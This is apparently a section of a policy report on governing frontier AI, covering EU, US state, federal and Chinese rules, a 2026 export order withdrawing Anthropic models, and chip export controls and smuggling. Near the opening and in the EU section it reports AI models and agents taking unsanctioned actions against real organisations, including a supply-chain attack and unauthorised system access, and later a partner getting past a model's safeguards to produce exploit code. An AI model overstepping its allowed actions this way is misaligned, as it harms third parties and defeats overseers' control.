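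Tests can also reveal dangers that nobody was looking for. During a routine British test of hacking ability in 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed this in August and changed its procedures, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). It later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack. Governments learned something important about how these models behave, but the people and organisations affected had not agreed to take part. An inspectorate that handles dangerous models needs its own secure facilities.

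### Why finding a danger is not enough

The earlier example of ten actors who promise restraint illustrates how much the lack of a blocking power could reduce the chance of success. With monitors who detected and reversed 90% of breaches, the five-year chance of success was 78%. If monitors still detected 90% but developers agreed to reverse only half of those, the chance would drop to about 25%. Better tests could not solve this problem, because even perfect detection would leave half of all breaches in place.

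Governments can block models by other means. On 12 June 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 and to keep foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic disabled access to both, as Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026) reported. Lutnick said he feared that countries such as China and Russia might use the models for intelligence work and cyberattacks. The institute is part of Lutnick's department, so its findings could in principle lead to such an order. But the decision was the secretary's, and no published rule requires a secretary to act when a test goes badly.

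The administration has since settled on voluntary tests of hacking ability. It finalised the details in August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. The official who announced this did not immediately explain what the government would measure or how it would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The framework was still secret in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In November, the administration refused to give key documents about it to a nonprofit that had sued for them (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). As long as the standard is secret, nobody outside the government and the companies can tell whether a model on sale has met it.

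## Laws on the most capable AI models

Unlike voluntary testing, a law can require every developer to take part and can set a public standard. Since 2023, the European Union, China and three American states have adopted binding rules that cover frontier models, and two American presidents have issued executive orders on these models. Few of these measures let anyone stop a dangerous model. The table also includes California's SB 1047 because the later state laws grew out of it, although it never became law itself.

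| Measure | What triggers it | Main duties | Penalty | In force | Who may stop a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | More than 10^25 FLOP of training, or a decision by the Commission | Assess and reduce severe risks, test, report serious incidents | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | The Commission, within the EU market |
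| US order of 2023 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Report training plans, test results and security measures | None in the order itself | October 2023 to January 2025 | Nobody |
| California SB 1047 | More than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in training costs | Safety plan, means of shutdown, audits, no release at unreasonable risk | Up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, then 30% | Never | A court, at the attorney general's request |
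| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | Up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 | Nobody |
| New York RAISE Act | Much as in California | Much as in California, with incident reports within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 | Nobody |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Much as in California, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | Civil fines | January 2027 | Nobody |
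| China's generative AI measures | A public service that could sway opinion or mobilise people | Security assessment, registration, control of content | Suspension, and fines under other laws | August 2023 | The regulator, before and after launch |
| US order of June 2026 | A secret score on tests of hacking ability | Voluntary early access for the government | None | June 2026 | Nobody, under the order itself |

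A training run of 10^26 FLOP uses a hundred trillion trillion operations, and the EU's threshold is a tenth of that, 10^25 FLOP. Developers know roughly how much compute a training run will use before they start it, so they can tell in advance whether a law with a compute threshold applies. But thresholds go out of date as training methods improve, and eventually someone may be able to train a model capable of causing a catastrophe with less than 10^25 FLOP.

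### Europe's power to recall a model

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control among the large-scale harms they must address, along with chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Developers must also notify the Commission once they know they are developing such a model, according to the Commission's help desk for the Act. This gives a regulator some warning before a model is finished, which the American state laws do not.

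Most of the relevant developers have signed a code of practice, published in July 2025, which gives them a recognised way to show compliance. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, a developer writes down which risks it considers acceptable, tests its model against those criteria, and develops, releases or uses the model only if it passes. This is the closest any of these regimes comes to a promise not to build something. But the developer sets the criteria and does most of the testing itself. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the signatories object that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to check what companies report about compute and test results.

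Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information, examine a model, require a developer to reduce risks, impose fines, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues". If a company offers to fix a problem during these talks, the Commission can make the offer legally binding, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. This could avoid months of litigation if the company wants to settle.

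The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained these powers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). After AI agents made by OpenAI and Anthropic gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems that summer, a Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the EU could recall models "in extreme cases". The EU had never before made this threat in connection with particular incidents, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). By October the AI Office had judged that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient and had sent them formal questions, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews story. In November the Commission was asking for more details, including how many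 incidents there had been and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Four months is a short time to judge a regulator, and a careful one would ask questions before recalling anything. Legal experts also disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One possible obstacle is an exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, finds four ways to read the Act as covering models that only the developer's own staff use, then weighs objections that rest partly on that exemption. If the objections succeed, a developer could run a catastrophic AI internally for months without falling under the Act. The Act also exempts military and national security uses altogether.

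A recall would remove a model only from the European market, so the developer could go on using and improving it in California.

The EU has also postponed part of the Act. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus moved the rules for high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) gives education, biometrics and migration as examples of the uses affected. The postponed rules do not limit who may train a frontier model, so critics who cite the delay as a retreat on catastrophic risk overstate it. The delay does count against the law's durability, since the EU changed the timetable only two years after passing it.

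### What California vetoed and what it kept

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model against theft and make sure it could shut down every copy it controlled. It would then have had to test whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or cyberattacks that did $500 million of damage. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model or used it for anything except training and testing. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026. The attorney general could have sued to stop a violation before anyone was hurt.

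Both houses passed the bill in August 2024 despite opposition from OpenAI, Google and Meta, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how they were used, and said smaller, more specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He warned that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also wrote that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside checks.

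Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, exactly a year after the veto. Large developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must inform the state of critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They must also send California summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model escaping its developer's control and contributing to more than fifty deaths or a billion dollars of damage. The law prohibits materially false statements about such risks.

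SB 53 kept the requirements for a written safety plan and incident reports, the whistleblower protections, and the plan for a public computing cluster. It dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the requirements for a shutdown capability and audits, and the heavier fines.

Newsom's stated objection does not explain this choice, because SB 53 also leaves out small and specialised models. It has the same threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and most of its duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The two bills differ mainly in what a developer has to do, and only the one he vetoed could have stopped a release.

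### New York, Illinois and the attempts to override them

New York also weakened its bill. In June 2025 its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines would have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators had agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments dropped the bar on deployment and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. In return, New York got a shorter deadline than SB 53's for reporting incidents and a dedicated office to oversee developers.

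Illinois went further in July 2026, when it became the first state to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028. An auditor can find out whether a company follows its own framework, which people can't learn from reading the published version. But a company with a weak framework can pass the audit and still be dangerous.

Meanwhile, federal politicians tried to override state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove that provision. Many senators wanted to protect state laws on other subjects, such as children's safety and the imitation of musicians' voices, so the vote was not an endorsement of regulating frontier models. An attempt to put a similar provision into the annual defence bill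 failed later that year. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered onerous.

A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, and New York and Illinois both enacted their laws after this order was issued. Congress has probably also become less likely to override the state laws. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to the Financial Times story that Uuk summarises. A future Congress could still replace the state laws with a single national law, which might be weaker or stronger.

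### China's approval before launch

Since August 2023, China's interim measures on generative AI have required companies to pass a security assessment and register before offering the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. A national technical standard sets out how to test the model, using a bank of at least 2,000 questions. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. Regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules.

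Most of the risks in that standard concern forbidden political content, discrimination, unfair business practices and violations of personal rights, which have little to do with global catastrophe. The measures also exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public in China, so a laboratory can train and use any model internally.

Still, China's AI industry has survived under these rules, contrary to the common argument that licensing would destroy an AI industry. Hundreds of services have registered since 2023, and Chinese developers have released some of the world's strongest open-weight models. An approval process for dangerous capabilities might be slower and more expensive than one for forbidden topics, but the Chinese government already examines every public chatbot, so it would not have to build the procedure from scratch.

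### How Washington withdrew two models

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to make developers report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. It also told officials to draft rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws, now marks the order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

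Trump's own order on frontier models took longer. According to Lawfare, the White House had invited technology executives to a signing ceremony but cancelled it hours beforehand, after phone calls from Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks and other industry figures. Some critics of the draft feared that voluntary review would turn into licensing. Twelve days after the cancellation, Trump signed a version that gave the government a shorter period of early access than the draft's 90 days.

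The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), signed on 2 June, directs the head of the National Security Agency to decide which models are "covered frontier models", based on secret tests of hacking ability. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other partners, and may work with officials to choose who else gets early access. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that the order continues a shift from the safety of AI systems to security against threats such as cyberattacks. A model that deceived its developers but had only moderate hacking skills might never count as a covered model. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) says the resulting framework also leaves out open models.

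Ten days after Trump signed this order, an export order forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. The Commerce Department's letter arrived on 12 June and barred foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using the models. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so it cut off everyone.

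The two sides disagree about how serious the danger was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports Sacks' account, in which a trusted partner had got past Fable 5's safeguards in a way that could yield a working cyberweapon, and Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) identifies the source as a report by Amazon researchers, who had got the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but it named the models, so others can repeat the test. The government has not published the evidence behind its order.

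The legal basis is uncertain too. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks the department probably relied on its power to require one company, by letter and with immediate effect, to get an export licence. It had previously used this power against sales of advanced chips to China. Officials had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. They could argue that the model's weights are controlled technology, or that some of its answers are. It is less clear that a foreigner who types questions into a website is receiving an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring such remote access under export law, which suggests that existing law did not cover it.

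On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and both models were available again the next day. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important models, staff to help with testing and a share of its compute for government research. According to the technology site Noqta, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned in his letter that the controls could return if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

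This is the best example so far of a government acting quickly. A department removed a frontier model from worldwide use within hours. But it had only ordered Anthropic to keep the models from foreigners, so American staff could lawfully have kept using and improving them. The concern was also what other people might do with the models, not whether Anthropic could control them.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

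In *The Many Open Questions*, an article on the legal website Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. He explains why in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, the left-leaning think tank where he directs technology policy. He argues that no single step creates a licence, but that the steps together have the same effect. The government decides what standard a model must meet, who can have it early and when the public can have it.

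His main evidence is how OpenAI released GPT-5.6. On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that OpenAI had planned an open launch but changed the plan at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for general release. OpenAI had agreed voluntarily, but it had just seen what could happen to a company that refused. By mid-July, according to a CNBC report carried in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), the administration was choosing which organisations got early access, a decision developers had previously made themselves.

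In reply, the administration can point to Section 3(c) of the June order, which rules out reading that section as authority for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A White House official also told CNBC that the White House does not approve releases. According to an article on Just Security, the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without authority from a statute, and courts would quickly have stopped an attempt.

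Both positions can be correct, because the disclaimer limits only what section 3 authorises. Commerce based its letter on export law, which the order does not change. A developer can therefore legally decline to join the voluntary framework and still receive an export order.

The framework falls short of ordinary licensing, however, in which an authority publishes its standard, accepts applications, gives reasons and allows appeals. Conner points out in Lawfare that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers, or whether it lets developers share them with other governments. He worries that a president could use such power to favour one company over another, or to give one political party early access to a model before an election. A partial remedy suggested in Tech Policy Press is to keep the test questions secret but publish a compute or capability threshold, so that developers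 know whether they face review.

The evidence for de facto licensing consists of one forced withdrawal and one delayed launch, both within a month. That is enough to conclude that the government can hold back a model when it wants to. Nobody yet knows whether it would hold back a model made by a company it liked, or act because of a danger other than hacking. The arrangement depends on an executive order and on one department's use of export law, so the next president could abandon it as quickly as Trump revoked Biden's order.

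Conner and Rozenshtein want Congress to replace this arrangement with a statute, and Anthropic has asked for binding rules that apply equally to every frontier developer. Several bills are pending, including the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, which would require disclosure, independent audits and security tests.

### From disclosure to prevention

The argument for starting with disclosure laws is that governments cannot regulate what they don't understand, and that laws tend to build on earlier ones. American states offer some evidence of the second point. California required developers to publish frameworks in September 2025, New York added faster incident reporting three months later, and Illinois added audits the following July. In Europe, the power to recall models took effect on schedule, a year after the first duties.

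American drug law developed in a similar way. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 mainly prohibited adulterated medicines and false labels. In 1938, after a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide had killed more than a hundred people, Congress began requiring manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. Disclosure did eventually lead to prevention, but it took 32 years and a disaster that the country could survive.

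Legislators may not have that much time. If progress continues at the rate the United Nations' scientific panel estimated, AI agents will be able to handle tasks about four to ten times as long as today's by January 2028, when the Illinois audits begin.

A more basic objection is that the states have improved detection but not enforcement. Legislators in California and New York voted to forbid unreasonably risky releases, but neither ban survived the governor's review. If every other state copied SB 53, governments would know far more about what developers were doing but would still have no power to stop them.

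A developer could comply with SB 53 by publishing a framework that accepts a 10% chance of catastrophe, testing its new model, accurately reporting a 9% risk and releasing the model. If it lies about the risk, it risks a fine of $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company with the full set of duties. The EU could fine that company up to 3% of revenue. Victims of an ordinary accident could also sue for negligence. Fear of such lawsuits may make companies more careful than the fines do, but no court would be left to award damages after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

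These laws are therefore the wrong kind of measure if one unrestrained developer could cause a global catastrophe. They help more if the rest of the world can contain a rogue AI, because a report within 72 hours gives others a chance to defend themselves, and a protected whistleblower may reveal a problem the company would have hidden. Even then they need strengthening. Mackenzie Arnold of the legal research group LawAI has called for mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate serious incidents and more insight into how developers use models internally.

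A preventive law would need a public standard and an official able to act on it before a model is finished. The EU has begun to set a standard but has never used its strongest power. The Commerce Department has acted within hours, though without a published standard. So far, both have focused on who can use a finished model. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that a law could also constrain the development of frontier AI, in ways that outsiders could verify and audit. Even SB 1047 would not have gone that far, since a developer with a written plan and adequate security could still have trained a model of any size.

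## Export controls on AI chips

None of the laws on frontier models caps how much compute a developer may use. American export controls come closer, because they limit which chips Chinese developers can buy. The United States introduced them in October 2022 to stay ahead of China, and they don't restrict American developers. They are still the closest thing to a real trial of compute governance, since one government has spent four years trying to keep AI hardware from a large, rich and determined country.

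### Why governments try to control chips

Chips are harder to copy than ideas or trained models, and a frontier developer needs many of them. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in a large training run. A run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, would keep about 29,000 H100s busy for 100 days.

Few companies can make such chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC manufactures nearly all of the best ones in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest features. A handful of governments could therefore restrict supply to everyone else. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) describes chips and chipmaking equipment as the foundation of the competition between the United States and China, because they determine how much compute each country can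 deploy.

### How the American rules changed

The October 2022 rules restricted chips based on how fast they do arithmetic and how fast they exchange data with other chips. As ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains, Nvidia responded with two chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800. They were roughly as good at arithmetic as the restricted A100 and H100, but Nvidia had slowed their connections enough to escape the rules. In October 2023, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security extended the restrictions to both chips. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20.

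The Biden administration issued the most ambitious rule, the "diffusion" rule, in its last days in January 2025. It would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that sorted countries into tiers. It would also have controlled exports of the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's analysis, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

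The Trump administration halted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and reversed that decision three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). By the end of the year it had also agreed to let Nvidia sell a much stronger chip, the H200. From 15 January 2026, officials would review such sales case by case instead of automatically refusing them, provided that the chip stayed below limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth (PolicyRisk, *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*). Chinese buyers also had to screen their own customers, including anyone who would use the chips remotely (Morgan Lewis, 2026). Nvidia sent the chips through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff.

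The head of the export bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed his staff to approve these sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. But in July he told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). By then the Chinese government was the obstacle. It began approving deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent only in August, under its own import licences, and required most of each company's allowance to stay outside mainland China (James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the third quarter, then said in November that it was no longer shipping them (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*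 (2026)).

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally abolished most of the diffusion rule and extended licensing to chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. It also required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

Officials can change export rules quickly, which helps with the speed requirement but makes the rules less durable. A company building a datacentre in Malaysia in early 2025 could not have predicted which chips it would be allowed to buy two years later, or which customers it could serve with them.

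### How many chips smugglers moved

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most thorough estimate of smuggling. The research group counted missing or diverted chips described in indictments and investigative journalism, and converted them to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. The documented cases alone came to nearly 300,000 by the end of 2025. Since much smuggling goes undetected, Epoch AI put the true total between 290,000 and 1.6 million with 90% confidence. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute.

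Epoch AI also estimates that the documented smuggling cases amount to roughly a quarter of the compute that China bought legally or made itself, which implies a legitimate stock of about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Smuggled compute would then make up from a fifth to more than half of China's total.

CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gave an earlier estimate of 10,000 to several hundred thousand smuggled chips for 2024 alone. Both estimates rely partly on what investigators happened to find, so customs records are a useful check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian trade figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

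Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia hardware drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts has reached China. That would be roughly a million H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells data on the chip industry, but some of its evidence is public. The value of the servers China reports receiving from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports sending. Part of that gap is harmless, because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it went first, and many of the servers contain ordinary processors. But servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia have an average price of $350,000 to $450,000, which is what AI servers cost.

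Documented smuggling alone brought in about ten times as many chips as a 100-day training run of 10^26 operations requires, though smugglers may have scattered them among many buyers. The controls have still failed to ensure that no Chinese company trains a large model. They are more effective at making compute scarcer and more expensive.

Enforcement against known suspects has also been slow. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). US officials suspect that it also diverted chips to China. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 but did not add Megaspeed to its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026. By then, reports about ties between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang,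 and a former head of Megaspeed had become a scandal, and Huang had resigned (he has since returned). Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (ABC News, 2026). If so, better detection would not have solved the problem, because officials already knew enough to act and held back for diplomatic reasons.

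### The gap in compute and the gap in models

Estimates of the American lead in compute vary with what is counted. The United Nations panel's figures for the largest AI supercomputers give a ratio of five to one. In *America and China*, a Freedom Frequency essay, Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution puts the ratio at about seven to one. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, uses nine to one. Estimates that leave out smuggled and rented chips, which are easy to miss, will exaggerate the lead.

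Epoch AI's study of a single site shows how outsiders can produce such numbers without anyone's permission. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined satellite images of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They counted and measured the cooling units on each building to estimate how much heat these could remove, and therefore how much power the computers inside could use. One zone had so little cooling that it probably held no powerful AI chips. Four other buildings could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Three of those seemed to be running, based on evidence that included what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower and coloured "ghosts" around fans that were turning as the satellite took its picture.

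Cottier and Bye used Huawei's estimated sales to work out which chips the Horinger datacentre probably contains. They estimated that it has about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, each with roughly three-quarters of the computing power of an H100, and 8,000 older ones. Together these are equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The interval is wide because satellite images show the cooling towers but not the chips. Horinger is probably one of the largest AI datacentres in China, but it has only 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

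Chinese models lag much less than these figures might suggest. Wang puts American laboratories six to nine months ahead, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that the gap could be up to nine months in the future. UK AISI found a slightly smaller gap in hacking ability between open-weight models, many of them Chinese, and closed ones.

By a rough calculation, a large lead in compute may amount to only a few months. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has been growing 2.5-fold a year. If every laboratory's compute grows at that rate, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, then what a laboratory can achieve grows as if its compute rose 7.5-fold a year.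 The Chinese laboratory would then reach the American laboratory's current level in about seven and a half months.

We can't tell from this how much of China's lag the controls caused. American companies also have more revenue and attract researchers from around the world, including China, and we can't observe how China would have done if it had been free to buy any chip.

### Domestic chips, rented compute and distillation

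China's first alternative to smuggling is to make its own chips. Somala and Bye estimate that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia, because its chips are weaker and it makes fewer of them. They expect large improvements by 2030 but think Huawei is unlikely to catch up, since the controls also deny it the best manufacturing equipment. The Chinese government has been willing to accept a chip shortage to help the domestic industry grow. In Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), Georgetown University researcher Jacob Feldgoise attributes the government's refusal of most H200s to this policy.

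Renting chips is easier, because a Chinese company can train a model over the internet on chips in Malaysia that never enter China. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably supply almost half of China's AI compute. On one reading of the rules, reported in The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole*, the withdrawal of the diffusion rule also left it unclear for almost a year whether Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries could buy restricted chips outright. Officials then issued guidance in May 2026 saying that subsidiaries needed licences too, but it let datacentres keep using chips they already had.

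The November rule goes further by requiring an exporter to get a licence if it knows that a datacentre will supply "significant" compute to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Datacentres that already do so have 90 days to obtain one. The threshold is 12 million points on the Commerce Department's scale of processing performance, or about 760 H100s, less than 1% of the estimated capacity at Horinger. Datacentres that share work over a network count as one, so a company can't avoid the rule just by splitting a job among them. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule brings the treatment of remote access closer to that of physical shipments. Nanos and colleagues point out, however, that a Chinese company could still legally build a datacentre in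 the United States and use it from abroad.

Distillation, which means training a model to imitate a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions, doesn't involve moving chips. It gives the developer some of the benefit of the compute that somebody else spent on the stronger model. International Business Times' *China Turns To American AI To Train Its Own Models* (2026) presents the practice as a new challenge to the chip restrictions, and notes official warnings that some forms could violate intellectual property protections. In a Reuters report from the same month, an American official said Washington considers distillation the main reason that Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

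Companies can ban accounts that seem to be harvesting answers for distillation, but a patient customer who spreads requests over many accounts looks much like many ordinary users. Distillation also makes a lead less useful. If a rival can copy much of each new model within months, the leader pays for advances that both get.

### How a compute threshold erodes

Even if nobody smuggled chips, rented computing power or distilled models, a fixed limit on compute would become less effective as training methods improved. Suppose that training a model with a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations today, and that this requirement falls to a third each year. After four years, it would take about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, or 1/81 as many.

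*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to fourteen months, based on models published between 2012 and 2023. Halving every eight months is a 2.8-fold fall each year, close to the rate in the example. The current rate may well be higher because developers now use AI for much of their research, so the last row of the table shows the effect of a tenfold annual fall.

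| How fast the requirement falls | Operations needed after four years | H100s needed for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 10^26 | 29,000 |
| Halves every 14 months | 9.3 × 10^24 | 2,700 |
| Halves every 8 months | 1.6 × 10^24 | 450 |
| Threefold a year | 1.2 × 10^24 | 360 |
| Halves every 5 months | 1.3 × 10^23 | 37 |
| Tenfold a year (assumed) | 10^22 | 3 |

At the central estimate, a run that now needs a purpose-built datacentre will fit on the 760 H100s that a Chinese company can rent without reaching the November threshold. At the faster rates, a small business could afford it. The table probably overstates the problem somewhat, because some improvements may help only in very large runs, and newer chips will change the number of machines required.

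Governments can lower a threshold every year, but each reduction brings more companies, universities and eventually hobbyists under the controls. Chip controls therefore work best while a dangerous model still takes a great deal of compute. They can delay small actors from becoming able to build one, but they won't prevent it. If one unrestrained actor is enough to cause a global catastrophe, the world needs another safeguard by then.

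### Whether this counts as a distributed process

Institutions in several countries help carry out the American export controls, but the United States designs them and pressures the other governments to conform. The Netherlands and Japan restrict some of their own exports of chipmaking equipment, and Singapore's police helped American agents inspect Megaspeed. A bill in the US Senate would compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions.

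The purpose of export controls is a bigger obstacle to calling them a pivotal process. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) write in *The Compute Coalition* that democracies have "a narrow window to pull ahead", which fairly summarises what most supporters want. A policy for pulling ahead, like an AI treaty modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, leaves the leading developers unrestricted. The controls restrict only the second-placed country, so on their own they couldn't end the acute risk period even if nobody smuggled a chip.

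Export controls might still help a later agreement. Parrack argues that a large lead in compute lets the United States slow down without falling behind China. Research doesn't speed up in proportion to compute, so a 3.5-fold advantage might make an American laboratory only about 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese one of equal ability. The American laboratory could instead match China's pace with a fraction of its compute and use the rest for safety and security. Parrack warns that the lead is illusory if China can distil American models or steal their weights. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) makes American restraint depend on ensuring that China also holds back. Washington could offer to relax the controls in return for Chinese restraint, since China would presumably value access to better chips. The controls have also given officials experience in tracing chips,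 which inspectors would need to do to verify a treaty.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* models how much two policies could change the ratio of compute installed in the United States to compute available to Chinese firms.

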